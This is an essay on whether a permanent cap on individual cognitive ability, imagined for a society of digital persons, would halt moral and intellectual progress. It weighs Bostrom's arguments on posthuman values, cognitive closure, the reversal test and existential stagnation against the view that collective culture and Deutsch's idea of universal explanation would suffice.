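# Would ceilings on cognitive growth freeze moral and intellectual progress?

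## What a ceiling on cognitive growth is, and what it would mean for progress to freeze

A ceiling on cognitive growth is a hypothetical rule that no single person may exceed a set level of general problem-solving ability. It comes up in discussions of futures in which people can raise their own intelligence by technical means. The clearest example of what it would involve is a society of digital persons, whose minds run on computers and could in principle be copied, sped up or modified. In *Transhumanist Values* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes one way to become a digital person, which is to have a computer replicate the detailed processing of one's brain. The person could then keep back-up copies and travel as information at the speed of light.

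Suppose a society lets its members live indefinitely, copy themselves and cooperate in groups of any size, but forbids anyone to think better than the most capable human alive today. A physicist there could work on a single problem for four thousand years alongside ten thousand copies of herself, but she could not become as far beyond Einstein as Einstein was beyond an average student. Her society might eventually run out of things to discover about nature or about how to live. It might instead keep making discoveries, but more slowly than a society without the rule, or the rule might make very little difference.

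The reason for the prohibition is safety. In the short essay *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2009) attributes humanity's dominance on Earth to its brains, since other animals have stronger muscles and sharper teeth. A person whose intelligence exceeded everyone else's by a comparable margin might dominate them in the same way. Courts and rivals would be much less able to restrain someone whose plans they could not follow. The danger could also compound among digital persons, because an enhanced mind might use its new ability to enhance itself again and then copy the result. Current proposals to ban or delay superintelligence, meaning a system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, start from much the same worry.

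Even Bostrom, who advocates enhancement, calls global security its "most fundamental and nonnegotiable requirement". By security he means avoiding existential risk, the risk of an outcome that would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. If a great deal of value lies above a permanent ceiling on cognitive growth, the ceiling could meet the second half of that definition, and a rule adopted to prevent an existential catastrophe could itself amount to one.

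### What the rule limits and what it leaves free

The ceiling is a rule that limits each individual's cognitive ability, but not how many people there are, how long they live or how much they communicate. A capped mind is a person, biological or digital, who lives under such a rule.

Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, separates ability from lifespan. He defines a posthuman as a being with at least one general capacity (healthspan, cognition or emotion) that greatly exceeds the maximum any current human could attain without new technology. The capped physicist is posthuman on this definition because of her healthspan alone. But Bostrom warns that these capacities overlap, and his "cognition" includes special faculties, such as those for music and mathematics, as well as memory, reasoning and attention. A cap on general problem-solving would therefore leave some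 room for dispute about whether someone with an ordinary intellect and a wholly new faculty for, say, seeing patterns in genetic data had exceeded the cap.

The ceiling does not apply to narrow tools such as calculators and chess programs, which already outperform people at their particular tasks, though nobody thinks of them as superior people. It would have to apply to any machine whose general ability exceeded the set level, whether or not anyone regarded the machine as a person, because otherwise the rule would not provide the intended safety.

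Ceilings also differ in height. *Destiny and Desire* (Blackford, 2021) takes up the philosopher Nicholas Agar's distinction between moderate and radical enhancement. Moderate enhancement improves abilities to levels within or close to what is currently possible for human beings, while radical enhancement improves them to levels that greatly exceed it. Agar uses Einstein as his marker for intellect. A ceiling at the present human maximum permits moderate enhancement but rules out radical enhancement. Almost everyone alive is well below that maximum, so a society that brought all its members up to the ceiling would have a far abler population than any in history.

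A ceiling could also be set well above the human maximum. Minds at that level might grasp truths just beyond human understanding, which would weaken objections based on those truths, but not objections based on truths beyond even those minds. A sensible level would also be harder to choose, because nobody has experience of minds above the human range and so nobody knows at what level they become dangerous.

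Ceilings can also be temporary or permanent. A temporary ceiling ends on a set date or when some condition is met, such as people having found a reliable way to make enhancement safe, while a permanent one has no such provision. In practice the line may blur, because people who enforce or benefit from a temporary rule can come to want to keep it. *Persistent Path-Dependence*, an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the long-term effects of AI, counts institutions enforced by artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities) among the fairly likely developments whose effects could be extremely persistent. A ceiling enforced this way might be very hard to repeal.

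### Speed, numbers and quality

In a 2014 book, also called *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished three forms that superintelligence might take, and the ceiling does not affect them equally.

- A **speed superintelligence** can do all that a human mind can do, only much faster. Bostrom's example is a digital copy of a human brain that runs at ten thousand times biological speed and writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon.
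- A **collective superintelligence** consists of a large number of smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many very general domains, vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system. Bostrom imagines a planet with our communications technology and a million times our population. If a Newton or an Einstein comes along once for every ten billion people, 700,000 of them would be alive there at the same time.
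- A **quality superintelligence** is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, describes it as able to carry out intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot. Bostrom conveys the size of the gap by comparing humans with chimpanzees and other animals.

The ceiling prohibits quality superintelligence but permits collective superintelligence. A society of digital persons could probably reach it sooner than Bostrom's crowded planet, because it can copy its best minds instead of waiting for more to be born. But Bostrom points out that a collective whose members integrate ever more closely may end up as a single large mind. Once ten thousand copies of the physicist think as one, the ceiling applies to them as an individual.

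Thinking faster makes a person abler if the authorities measure ability by what she can solve before a deadline, but not if they measure it by what she can solve given unlimited time. A government worried about security would probably care about deadlines. The choice of measure makes little difference to what a society can ever find out. A day of thought at ten thousand times human speed equals about twenty-seven years at normal speed, and a person who lives indefinitely can think for twenty-seven years, provided she can keep track of her reasoning. The ceiling is best understood as a limit on the quality of thought, and any restriction on speed as another reason discoveries might come later.

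They could come much later, because adding people does not always make up for each person being slow. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. Someone who thinks and acts ten times as fast finds it in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching at once find it only a little sooner than one would. Extra people help most when they can divide a task and work on the parts in parallel.

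Bostrom also distinguishes between an intelligence's direct reach, which covers what it can do as it is, and its indirect reach, which includes whatever it could do after first building something better. Any of the three forms of superintelligence could in time develop the technology for the other two, so their indirect reach is equal. Bostrom places present-day humanity in the same class, assuming that people will eventually be able to create some form of superintelligence. The distinction matters more for a capped society than for the one he had in mind, because a permanent ceiling rules out building something better. Capped minds might know how to build a quality superintelligence, but the law would still prevent them from doing so. They would be limited to what they and their permitted tools could do directly, however numerous and long-lived they were.

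### Rate and reach

A ceiling on cognitive growth could limit the rate of progress, meaning how fast knowledge grows, or a society's reach, meaning the set of truths it could ever come to know. Bostrom has made claims about both. His 2009 essay suggests that human brain power is arguably the chief rate-limiting factor in the development of civilisation. Someone could accept this and still think that humans will eventually discover every truth. In *Transhumanist Values*, he suggests that human brains may also limit our reach by capping our ability to discover philosophical and scientific truths. If he is right, more time would not overcome that limit.

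An example with invented numbers shows the difference between progress that keeps slowing but has no limit and progress that approaches a limit. Knowledge is counted in units, and *t* is the number of years since a society adopted its ceiling. In one society, knowledge grows as 100 × log₂(1 + *t*/100). The first hundred units take a century, and each further hundred takes twice as long as the one before, with no limit on the total. In another society, only 200 units are within reach, and each century its members find half of what is left, so knowledge grows as 200 × (1 − 2^(−*t*/100)).

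| Years under the ceiling | Slowing curve | Levelling curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 58 | 59 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 150 | 132 | 129 |
| 300 | 200 | 175 |
| 700 | 300 | 198 |
| 3,100 | 500 | 200 |

Only the levelling curve describes a freeze, in which progress ends for good because everything within reach has been found. The formula never quite reaches 200, but after about 765 years less than one unit remains. On the slowing curve, it takes more than twenty years to add a single unit by the year 3,100. People living then might well complain of stagnation, but their descendants will eventually pass any given level of knowledge.

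For the first 150 years, the two curves stay within three units of each other. A historian in either society would see discoveries becoming rarer but could not tell from that record alone which curve her society was on. Slowing progress is therefore weak evidence of a freeze. An argument that a ceiling would cause a freeze has to address what minds under that ceiling can reach.

The usual candidate for a ceiling on cognitive growth is cognitive closure, the inability of a kind of mind to grasp certain truths, however long it tries. Closure to some truths does not by itself freeze progress. A mathematician who could think only about even numbers would miss half of the whole numbers but would never run out of new ones. Progress stops only if the truths within reach are finite in number, or at least the ones worth finding are, since a society can always compute more digits of pi. It is also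 possible, and perhaps more troubling, that a society with such a ceiling would make worthwhile discoveries forever but never reach the ones that mattered most.

A temporary ceiling cannot cause a freeze if it does end, because the progress it blocked then becomes possible. It can still delay that progress by centuries, and the people who live through the delay lose out.

### Moral progress and choices that nobody can undo

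Moral progress is lasting improvement in moral beliefs, practices or institutions. The abolition of slavery is a standard example. Its causes are not obvious. Wei Dai (2026), in *The Long (Self-)Correction*, calls humanity's apparent progress on its moral and philosophical failings mysterious. In reply, the philosopher Toby Ord credits a very messy process that ran through philosophy, politics, civil society and religion over thousands of years.

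Ord is also one of the main proponents of the long reflection, a proposed period for working out what to do with the long-term future before anyone makes irreversible choices about it. He thinks humanity should first reach existential security, a place where existential risk "is low and stays low", as he is quoted in *What is existential security*, a post on his book *The Precipice*. Proposed lengths for the reflection range from centuries to perhaps a million years, according to *Long reflection*, an encyclopedia entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists. The idea does not strictly require a ceiling on cognitive growth, since one description in *Quotes about the long reflection* has civilisation thinking "perhaps with the aid of improved cognitive ability".

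Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. A society that delays enhancement this century can usually still choose it in the next, but one that creates minds far more capable than those of its members may be unable to reverse that decision. Delay has this advantage only as long as the society remains free to choose enhancement later.

Lock-in is the loss of that freedom. Values or institutions become so fixed that later generations cannot change them. It differs from a freeze because a locked-in society may be able to see that it has gone wrong but unable to do anything about it. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* lists the first immortal beings and the ability to make lasting changes to oneself among the developments that could fix the future's course for a very long time. The society of digital persons restricts self-modification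 but allows unlimited lifespans. Its ceiling might therefore prevent lock-in through self-modification while still allowing it through the founders, who wrote the rule and never die.

There are three broad views on the ceiling. The first is that only minds smarter than ours can discover some truths, so a permanent ceiling would put those truths out of reach. The second is that many capped minds, with decent institutions and enough time, can discover everything worth discovering. The third is that growth should wait until humanity has reflected longer, because people can lift a ceiling later but may never be able to reverse what happens without one.

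## The view that some truths need smarter minds

Nick Bostrom's *Transhumanist Values* gives a short and well-known case that some truths need smarter minds. Bostrom was defending the general transhumanist view that people should be free to use technology to go well beyond present human limits, rather than arguing against ceilings specifically. But his argument also applies to ceilings, because a ceiling at the present human maximum would make permanent the limits he wants people to be able to leave behind.

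### From chimpanzees to humans

Bostrom's argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Chimpanzees lack the mental equipment to understand what it is like to be human. Human ambitions, philosophies, societies and relationships are beyond them.
2. Nothing suggests that human brains, which are also products of biology, are free of similar limits.
3. So there are probably ways of living, thinking, feeling and relating to others that humans can neither enter nor realistically imagine.
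4. Some of these may be extremely valuable.

The argument bears on ceilings because more time or more companions would not help the chimpanzee. A troop of ten thousand chimpanzees who lived for four thousand years would still not work out what an election is.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that nothing exempts humans from such limits. Humans have language, writing and mathematics, and the physicist David Deutsch thinks such abilities make people universal explainers, able in principle to understand anything that can be understood. If evolution crossed such a threshold between chimpanzees and humans, the limits of chimpanzees are poor evidence about ours. But a creature that had crossed one threshold might not know it was stuck below another, so the comparison at least shows that humans should not assume they are exempt.

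Bostrom's claim about value is only that some of the possible kinds of mind may be excellent. It could be true even if most of them were dull or miserable.

Bostrom then offers a possible sign that humans have already reached a limit. Philosophers have not found solid, generally accepted answers to many of the traditional big questions, such as whether people have free will. He suggests that this could be because humans are not smart enough for such enquiry. They may only be able to theorise about oversimplified versions of the truth that fit inside a human brain.

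There are other explanations for philosophy's record. Once people learn how to answer a philosophical question, it tends to move to another field, as questions about the nature of matter moved to physics, so the questions left in philosophy are mostly the ones nobody has learned to answer. Some of these may be confused and have no answer. There have also been few philosophers, and they have worked for only about 2,500 years. Each of these explanations fits the lack of agreement about as well as Bostrom's does, and he presents his own only as a possibility.

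Bostrom attributes the limit to a lack of brainpower. He compares it to our inability to visualise a sphere in 200 dimensions, or to read every book in the Library of Congress with perfect recall and understanding. He does not claim that posthuman thoughts would be logically out of reach, that no computer could carry them out, or that no finite sentence in a human language could express them.

This makes his view more credible, since he does not have to posit truths that are mysterious in themselves, but it also gives his opponents a reply. Nobody can picture a ball of radius 1 in 200 dimensions, but any competent mathematician can show that its volume is π¹⁰⁰/100!, or about 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁰⁹. If the library holds twenty-five million books, a person who reads one a day will finish in about 68,000 years, which is no obstacle to someone who lives indefinitely. A capped society could at least write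 down any truth that fits into a finite sentence.

Bostrom can answer that people can write something down without understanding it. The mathematician knows the volume of the ball but has no intuitive grasp of the shape, and the reader of the library will have forgotten most of it by the time she finishes. If an important truth is apparent only to someone who holds a million facts in mind at once, a society with those facts spread across a thousand people may never notice it. Whether notes, tools and colleagues can substitute for a larger mind is a practical question that the chimpanzee comparison does not settle.

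### Problems, mysteries and closed minds

Bostrom's limit is quantitative. The linguist Noam Chomsky and the philosopher Colin McGinn have argued that the kind of mind humans have limits what they can understand.

In the 1970s Chomsky divided open questions into problems, which people have some idea how to approach, and mysteries, which remain as obscure as when people first asked them. His usual illustration is that rats can learn many mazes but not one in which the correct route depends on the prime numbers, because they have no such concept and no way to acquire it.

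Chomsky thinks that limits of this kind come from the same inborn structure that gives people their abilities. Children learn a language quickly from fragmentary evidence because their minds are prepared for languages of a certain form. The same preparation would make a language of a very different form hard or impossible for them to learn. If humans have a similar inborn talent for certain kinds of scientific theory, true theories of other kinds may be beyond them. He suspects that the ordinary ability to choose freely what to say and do is beyond human understanding in this way.

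McGinn introduced the term "cognitive closure" in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), and he traces closure to how a kind of mind forms concepts. A monkey may be able to grasp what is closed to a rat, and a human may be able to grasp what is closed to a monkey.

McGinn applied the idea to consciousness. He assumes that some natural property of the brain explains how it produces experience. Humans can look for this property in two ways. Through introspection, a person learns about her experiences, but not about how they depend on her brain. Through the senses, scientists learn about the brain, but only as an object in space, and McGinn argues that the theories they infer from such observations will only introduce more things of the same sort. Neither method reveals the property that connects the brain to experience. He concludes that humans are closed to it, although it is not supernatural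 and another kind of mind might understand it easily.

The standard objection is that failure so far does not show inability. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte declared that people would never learn the chemical composition of the stars. Within thirty years astronomers were identifying elements in starlight. Someone in 1835 could have called the composition of the stars a mystery as confidently as anyone now calls consciousness one. The philosopher Daniel Dennett added that the comparison with animals breaks down because a monkey cannot even ask about electrons, whereas humans understand the questions that they supposedly cannot answer.

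McGinn can reply that he identifies the two sources of the relevant human concepts and gives a reason why neither could supply the missing one, rather than extrapolating from past failure. Comte had no such account of why starlight could never carry information about chemistry. People can also understand a question without being able to understand its answer. A six-year-old can ask why the sky is blue and be unable to follow the physics. She will probably be able to follow it as an adult, but a ceiling would prevent adults from making a similar gain in ability. And if humans cannot even formulate questions about some truths, no list of unsolved problems would include those truths.

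This reply depends on McGinn's premise that theories about the brain can never introduce concepts of a really new kind. Physicists have come to accept curved spacetime and quantum states, neither of which looks much like anything they observed while developing those ideas. McGinn could insist that these are still physical concepts, but it is hard to know in advance how far such conceptual growth can go. It remains a serious possibility that human minds are closed to particular truths, but nobody has shown that they are.

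Closure also gives only limited support to the case against a ceiling. If closure depends on how a mind forms concepts, making the mind more powerful in the same way may not help. A rat that learned ordinary mazes ten times as fast would still not have the concept of a prime number. The mind would need a new faculty. A ceiling might permit some new faculties while forbidding many enhancements that would not overcome closure. McGinn's argument therefore counts against a ceiling mainly if new ways of forming concepts come only with higher general ability. That may well be so, since humans have both more concepts and more general ability than chimpanzees, but neither McGinn nor Chomsky set out to show it.

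### Values that people cannot yet appreciate

Bostrom extends the argument from truths in general to ethics, where he says humans may be unable to appreciate some of the things most worth having. An obvious worry is that such things would be good only for posthumans, and that someone who pursued them would be giving up her own values for those of an alien. Bostrom answers with the philosopher David Lewis's theory of value.

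As Bostrom states the theory, a thing counts among a person's values in exactly those cases where she would want to want it, given full acquaintance with it and the clearest thinking she could manage. The phrase "want to want" excludes desires that people would rather not have. A smoker who is trying to quit wants a cigarette but does not want to want one, so smoking is not among her values. The theory requires acquaintance and clear thinking because people can be ignorant or confused about what they would care for.

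On this theory, people can have values that they do not recognise. Nicholas Agar gives the example of someone who likes music but cannot fully understand or enjoy Bach's *Mass in B Minor*. The Mass may already be among her musical values, if she would enjoy it once she was acquainted with it. She has a disposition that she has had no chance to exercise, just as a sugar cube is soluble before anyone puts it in water.

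Bostrom thinks that people may lack the senses or intellect to become fully acquainted with some posthuman values, yet be disposed to embrace them if they could. If he is right, a ceiling would keep people from realising some of their own ideals.

Lewis's theory suggests that a Roman slave owner may have been committed to abolition without knowing it, if he would have wanted to oppose slavery once he was fully acquainted with the lives of slaves and thought clearly about them. But he presumably did not lack intelligence. The theory helps the case against a ceiling only where acquaintance or clear thought takes more ability than the ceiling allows. Whether smarter minds would agree with one another about ethics is a separate question.

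Lewis's description of the ideal conditions is also ambiguous. He asks for the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance. If that means the fullest acquaintance possible for a person as she is, then goods that no human can imagine do not count as human values. If it means the acquaintance she would have after radical enhancement, they can count, but then the person whose reaction settles the matter is very different from the one whose values are in question. Blackford points out that radical enhancement would change the standards by which people later judged the decision to enhance. A posthuman's approval of a good may therefore show that it was always among her values, or only that the enhancement changed them.

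Agar uses another example to raise the same problem for Bostrom. Posthumans with a highly developed sense of smell might come to treasure the scent of dog excrement. It does not seem to follow that people value it now, or that parents should enhance their children to love it. Enhancement that adds values can also remove ones people already hold. Agar compares Bostrom to a home buyer ready to purchase "sight unseen".

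*Why Should We Become Posthuman?* (2019), by the philosopher Andrés Vaccari, is the source for these examples from Agar and develops the complaint into a general argument. Vaccari disputes the claim that people should become posthuman because posthuman lives will be better. He argues that people can accept this claim on the basis of reasons only if they can understand those reasons. Someone who has never tried kite-surfing can still decide to take it up because she thinks it is safe, expects it to be fun and likes flying. But she can have no such reasons for pursuing goods she cannot comprehend, Vaccari argues, because an unknown "by definition cannot be a reason".

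Vaccari adds that the outcome is incalculable because a posthuman future would result from countless choices by people with different values, so those who endorse it do not know what they are endorsing. He also argues that greater capacity does not reliably produce greater benefit. He borrows the case of Cynthia, an imaginary woman with exceptional empathy and emotional intelligence, who could have been a kind social worker but instead sells nonexistent properties to vulnerable retirees. Bostrom pictures a large space of possible lives, of which humans occupy a small part. Vaccari objects that this picture does not show which lives outside the human part would be better. Gills for breathing underwater and eyes that see the whole electromagnetic spectrum both fall outside it, and the picture gives no reason to prefer either one to the other, or to what people have now. He concludes that posthumanity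 is an unintelligible concept with no moral force, and that people should judge particular enhancements case by case.

Vaccari seems right that unimaginable goods cannot guide particular choices. Advice to explore new realms of value does not help parents choose an enhancement for their child. But opponents of a ceiling object to a rule that permanently closes off a whole range of enhancements, and people often have reason to keep options open without knowing what they are. For example, a child who is learning to read cannot yet appreciate novels, but that is no reason to keep her illiterate.

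The child has parents and teachers who have read novels and can vouch for them, but nobody can vouch for posthuman goods. The nearest substitute is the historical record. In a joint paper, Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, early relatives of humans, debating whether to raise their intelligence to the modern human level. The tribe could not have foreseen literature, science, humour or most of what people now value about being human. This is some evidence that large increases in intelligence bring unforeseen benefits, though it is a single case and the people judging it are its beneficiaries.

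Vaccari applies his principle to both sides of the enhancement debate, so a vague fear of an appalling posthuman future counts no more than a vague hope for a wonderful one. This weakens the case for a security ceiling less than the case against one, because people understand what it would be like to be killed or ruled by someone who could outwit them. If only intelligible reasons count, opponents of the ceiling have to rely on benefits they can name, such as cures for diseases and answers to scientific questions, and capped minds might obtain many of those anyway.

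### The reversal test

In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) try to shift the burden of proof onto opponents of enhancement. They suspect that much of the opposition comes from status quo bias, an irrational preference for an option because it is the existing one. They cite a survey that asked Californian electricity customers, some of whom had much more reliable service than others, to choose among six combinations of reliability and price. Of the customers with reliable service, 60.2 per cent chose to keep it and 5.7 per cent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. Of those with unreliable service, 58.3 per cent chose to keep it and only 5.8 per cent chose the reliable kind.

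Bostrom and Ord check for the same bias about intelligence by asking anyone who thinks that safely raising it would have bad consequences overall whether it would be better to lower it. Almost everyone says no. These people are committed to thinking that the present level is a local optimum, a point from which a small change in either direction makes things worse. If intelligence can take a wide range of values and only a few are local optima, it would be a coincidence for humanity to be at one. Those who think it is therefore need to explain why, and if they can't, there is reason to suspect bias.

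Bostrom and Ord consider several explanations. Evolution might have tuned human intelligence to the best level, as it probably tuned the size of the heart relative to the body. But modern life makes different demands from life on the savanna, and evolution selects for reproduction, not wellbeing. The costs of transition, such as new school curricula, would be temporary, while the benefits would last. Even people who think only benefits to existing individuals matter would mostly regard becoming less intelligent as bad for them, so they have reason to regard becoming more intelligent as good.

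They propose a second version, the double reversal test. Suppose a poison that nobody can remove enters the water supply and causes mild brain damage, which scientists offset with a permanent enhancement. Years later the poison is about to disappear, which will leave everyone smarter than before the accident. Hardly anyone would want to add more poison to prevent this. Refusing to add it has the same result as enhancing a population that had never been poisoned, so people who would refuse have a strong reason to favour enhancement in the ordinary case too.

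The reversal test is harder to use against a ceiling set for security than against the objections to enhancement that Bostrom and Ord had in mind. The ceiling's supporters need not think that the present average is ideal, and they can welcome enhancement for everyone below the human maximum. To meet the test, they have to explain why the ceiling should be neither lower nor higher. They can argue that lowering it would add little safety, because no one has yet come to rule the world by intelligence alone, and would mean damaging the most capable people alive. They can also argue that raising it could let someone become too capable for everyone else to restrain.

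The security argument is convincing only if the danger begins near the human maximum, and nobody knows where it begins. A person slightly more able than Einstein would surely be no threat to civilisation. If the ceiling could safely go up a little, its supporters have to explain why it should not, and then answer the same question at the new level. The reversal test is therefore most effective against small increases, where the security argument is weakest. For large increases, the test is weaker and the security argument stronger. Bostrom and Ord in effect acknowledge this in a footnote, where they write that a very large change gives a less definite verdict because a wide interval is more likely than a narrow one to contain a local optimum.

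Another of their footnotes, on inequality, is more useful to supporters of the ceiling. Bostrom and Ord note that making someone of average welfare either better or worse off makes society less equal, so equality really is at a local optimum there. Security may work in much the same way. If every member of a digital society is at the ceiling, raising one of them creates a gap between her and the rest, and that gap would let her dominate them.

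The poisoned water example shows why this matters. Suppose a software fault dulls every mind in the digital society, engineers compensate for it, and the fault later clears up, leaving everyone above the ceiling. To enforce the rule, the authorities would have to damage the whole population. If gaps between people are the only danger, that would be pointless, and a rule that let everyone rise together would be safer than it sounds. Supporters of a fixed ceiling have to explain why high ability would be dangerous even if everyone shared it. They could point out that a smarter population might invent more destructive weapons, but it might also get better at defending itself.

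The philosopher Steve Clarke (2016) argues that Bostrom and Ord overlooked one way to meet the burden of proof, and that their test is useful in fewer circumstances than they think. The test has a more basic limit when applied to a security ceiling, which is that it only requires supporters to explain their position. Once they have cited the risk of catastrophe, the remaining questions are how large that risk is and what people would gain by taking it.

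Bostrom and Ord say that uncertainty favours the status quo only if the expected losses from change exceed the expected gains. A simple model shows what this implies for a permanent ceiling. Let a future under the ceiling be worth 1. Suppose that lifting the ceiling leads to a catastrophe worth 0 with probability *p*, and otherwise to a future worth 1 + *g*. Lifting it has the higher expected value if

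(1 − *p*)(1 + *g*) > 1, or equivalently *g* > *p*/(1 − *p*).

With a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, the future without a ceiling has to be at least 11 per cent better to justify the gamble. With a 50 per cent risk, it has to be twice as good. Bostrom and Ord would add that a capped society also faces dangers, such as pandemics and threats nobody yet understands, which greater intelligence might avert. If the capped society has a 5 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, the improvement needed to justify a 10 per cent risk falls to about 6 per cent.

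The result then depends almost entirely on *g*, and Bostrom and Vaccari disagree about it. If goods beyond human comprehension would make the future a hundred times better, lifting the ceiling would be worth a risk of almost 99 per cent. Most people will find that hard to accept, and Vaccari would include in *g* only benefits that people can describe. The model also leaves out the option of lifting the ceiling later, when the risk may be lower, so it applies only to ceilings meant to be permanent.

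### Permanent stagnation

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom lists permanent stagnation alongside extinction as a form of existential catastrophe. It occurs if humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, which he defines as having capabilities that bring economic productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. One of his examples in a 2002 paper was a world government that uses advanced surveillance or mind control to secure itself against revolt, and so permanently prevents people from becoming posthuman. A permanent, well-enforced ceiling on cognitive growth could have the same effect, even if the people who imposed it had much better intentions.

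Under Bostrom's 2013 definition, a society of capped minds would not count as stagnant if it could eventually develop nearly all feasible technology, because it would then reach technological maturity despite the ceiling. It might still miss most of what makes a future valuable. Bostrom would class that outcome as a flawed realisation of humanity's potential, which he also counts as an existential catastrophe.

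How bad this would be depends partly on one's ethics. *Existential risk is badly named*, a post on the EA Forum, contrasts extinction risks with what it calls stagnation risks. Preventing extinction would be a priority on most ethical and empirical views, but the importance of preventing stagnation depends much more on which future developments one thinks are desirable, and how desirable. Someone who cares mainly that people are free from suffering might regard billions of long, contented lives under a ceiling as a great success, while someone who thinks the best forms of understanding, art and love are above the ceiling would say that the society had lost most of what it could have had.

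The strongest claim opponents of a permanent ceiling could make is that it would be an existential catastrophe even if it worked as intended. To support this claim, they need to show that some truths or ways of life are enormously valuable, that capped minds could never attain them, and that the ceiling would never be lifted. Bostrom's comparison with chimpanzees makes it plausible that such goods exist, but it does not show how valuable they are or that many capped minds working together could not attain them.

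## The view that many capped minds, institutions and time are enough

People who think a capped society would do well say the main thing Bostrom's comparison with chimpanzees leaves out is that humans accumulate knowledge. They argue that a ceiling on individual ability would not stop this. A human child can draw on writing, arithmetic and several thousand years of other people's discoveries, whereas a young chimpanzee has about as much to learn from as its grandparents did.

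### Old brains and new knowledge

The historical argument is that human brains have changed little over tens of thousands of years while knowledge has grown enormously, so the growth must have come from something other than better brains. Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016), in *Innovation in the collective brain*, point out that humans began spreading out of Africa about sixty thousand years ago and had settled most major ecosystems, from rainforest to frozen tundra, by about twelve thousand years ago. Humans did this largely by inventing tools and social practices, with some help from local genetic adaptation. Their descendants went on to invent farming, writing, algebra and vaccines.

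The evidence that brains stayed much the same is indirect, because skulls preserve little beyond the brain's size and shape. According to *The Evolutionary History of Common Genetic Variants Influencing Human Cortical Surface Area*, skulls became rounder within the last 300,000 years, and brains may have changed later in ways that skulls do not reveal. Living people provide better evidence. Some populations separated more than forty thousand years ago, long before anyone farmed or wrote, and their children can still learn one another's languages and sciences. Unless each population evolved the same improvements separately, their common ancestors probably had the necessary abilities too.

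A rival explanation is that a genetic change upgraded the brain and set off the growth of culture. *The acheulean handaxe*, a paper on early stone tools, describes a problem with the timing. An upgrade around 100,000 years ago could explain why many signs of modern behaviour appear at African sites between 90,000 and 70,000 years ago. But those signs disappear between about 75,000 and 60,000 years ago and return later. This is much easier to explain if populations forgot techniques and reinvented them than if brains got worse and then better again.

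The argument also applies to ethics. The Europeans who stopped burning heretics and abolished slavery had much the same brains as those who had burned heretics and kept slaves. Toby Ord is confident of further progress partly because of three thousand years of moral improvement.

Knowledge also makes individuals better at thinking. Muthukrishna and Henrich use this to explain the rise in IQ scores over time, which was too fast for genetic change to be a likely cause. This creates a practical problem for a ceiling enforced with a test, because better schooling and concepts might take some people over the limit without any change to their brains.

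History shows that human brains had a great deal of unused capacity, but it does not show how much is left. Supporters of a permanent ceiling therefore still need a reason to think that human understanding has no limit.

### Universal explainers

David Deutsch argues in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity* that any mind able to create explanations is a universal explainer, so there is only one threshold to cross, and humans have crossed it.

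Deutsch draws an analogy with number systems in a passage Nat Eliason quotes in *The Beginning of Infinity by David Deutsch*. People could extend an ancient numeral system by adding symbols for larger numbers, but there was always a largest symbol. Once a digit's value depended on its position, ten symbols were enough to write every whole number. Deutsch calls this kind of change a jump to universality.

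In *David Deutsch*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Deutsch makes a two-part argument about minds. The first part, about hardware, is that thinking is a form of computation and a brain can perform the basic operations that make up every computation. With enough time and memory, it could therefore run any program that any other mind could run. Other minds' hardware could be better only in speed and memory, and Deutsch argues in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019) that technology can equalise both.

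The second half is about concepts. The astronomer Martin Rees thinks extraterrestrials might understand something as far beyond humans as quantum mechanics is beyond apes, because their brains have parts that ours lack. Deutsch replies that a specialised part of a brain can only be another computer. If someone were born without the part that produces mathematical insight, a device that sent the same signals to the rest of her brain would work equally well.

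This reply is a problem for anyone who uses Deutsch's argument to defend a ceiling. A device that gave people a new kind of mathematical insight might well take them over the limit, and so might extra speed and memory. The argument supports unlimited reach only for humans who are free to enhance themselves. Bostrom calls this indirect reach, and a permanent ceiling would leave people with only their direct reach. Deutsch is also unlikely to support a ceiling, since he considers it a fallacy that the ability to run on better hardware would make artificial minds uniquely dangerous.

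Universal hardware does not guarantee a universal mind either. A laptop can run any program, but a laptop running a chess program only plays chess. Deutsch accepts that an ape's brain could probably run a human mind after intricate changes to its neurons, yet he does not think apes can create explanations. Whether humans can grasp every truth must therefore depend on their mental software, and Chomsky and McGinn suspect that this software rules out certain concepts. Deutsch thinks all thinkers create knowledge in fundamentally the same way, by guessing explanations and criticising them. That may be true, but two minds using the same method can make different guesses, and people cannot criticise an idea that never occurs to any of them.

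He also holds that anything the laws of nature allow is achievable "given the right knowledge". Supporters of a ceiling can agree, but this leaves open whether capped minds could create that knowledge.

### Pencils and working memory

Supporters of a ceiling need a version of Deutsch's argument in which notebooks, computers and colleagues can substitute for a larger brain, and Deutsch has one. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes a passage in which he says that computers can help people understand things just as pencil and paper have, and cites Einstein's remark, "My pencil and I are more clever than I."

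One commenter replies, much as Bostrom could, that being able to calculate something is different from understanding it. He says that with infinite time and an infinite notebook he could probably compute the Ackermann function, a rule that turns small numbers into enormous ones, for the inputs 5 and 5, but he would still not understand the result. Even for the inputs 4 and 2, the answer has 19,729 digits, and for 4 and 3 it has more digits than there are atoms in the observable universe.

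Another reply is an analogy with a child in kindergarten, who could learn to carry out every step of an adult's reasoning about semiconductors without knowing why he was doing any of it. If he forgot the result, he could not work it out again and might not notice that he had forgotten it. Similarly, a capped society might correctly calculate what a superintelligence would think without any of its members understanding it. And if the calculation amounted to running the superintelligence, the rule would forbid it.

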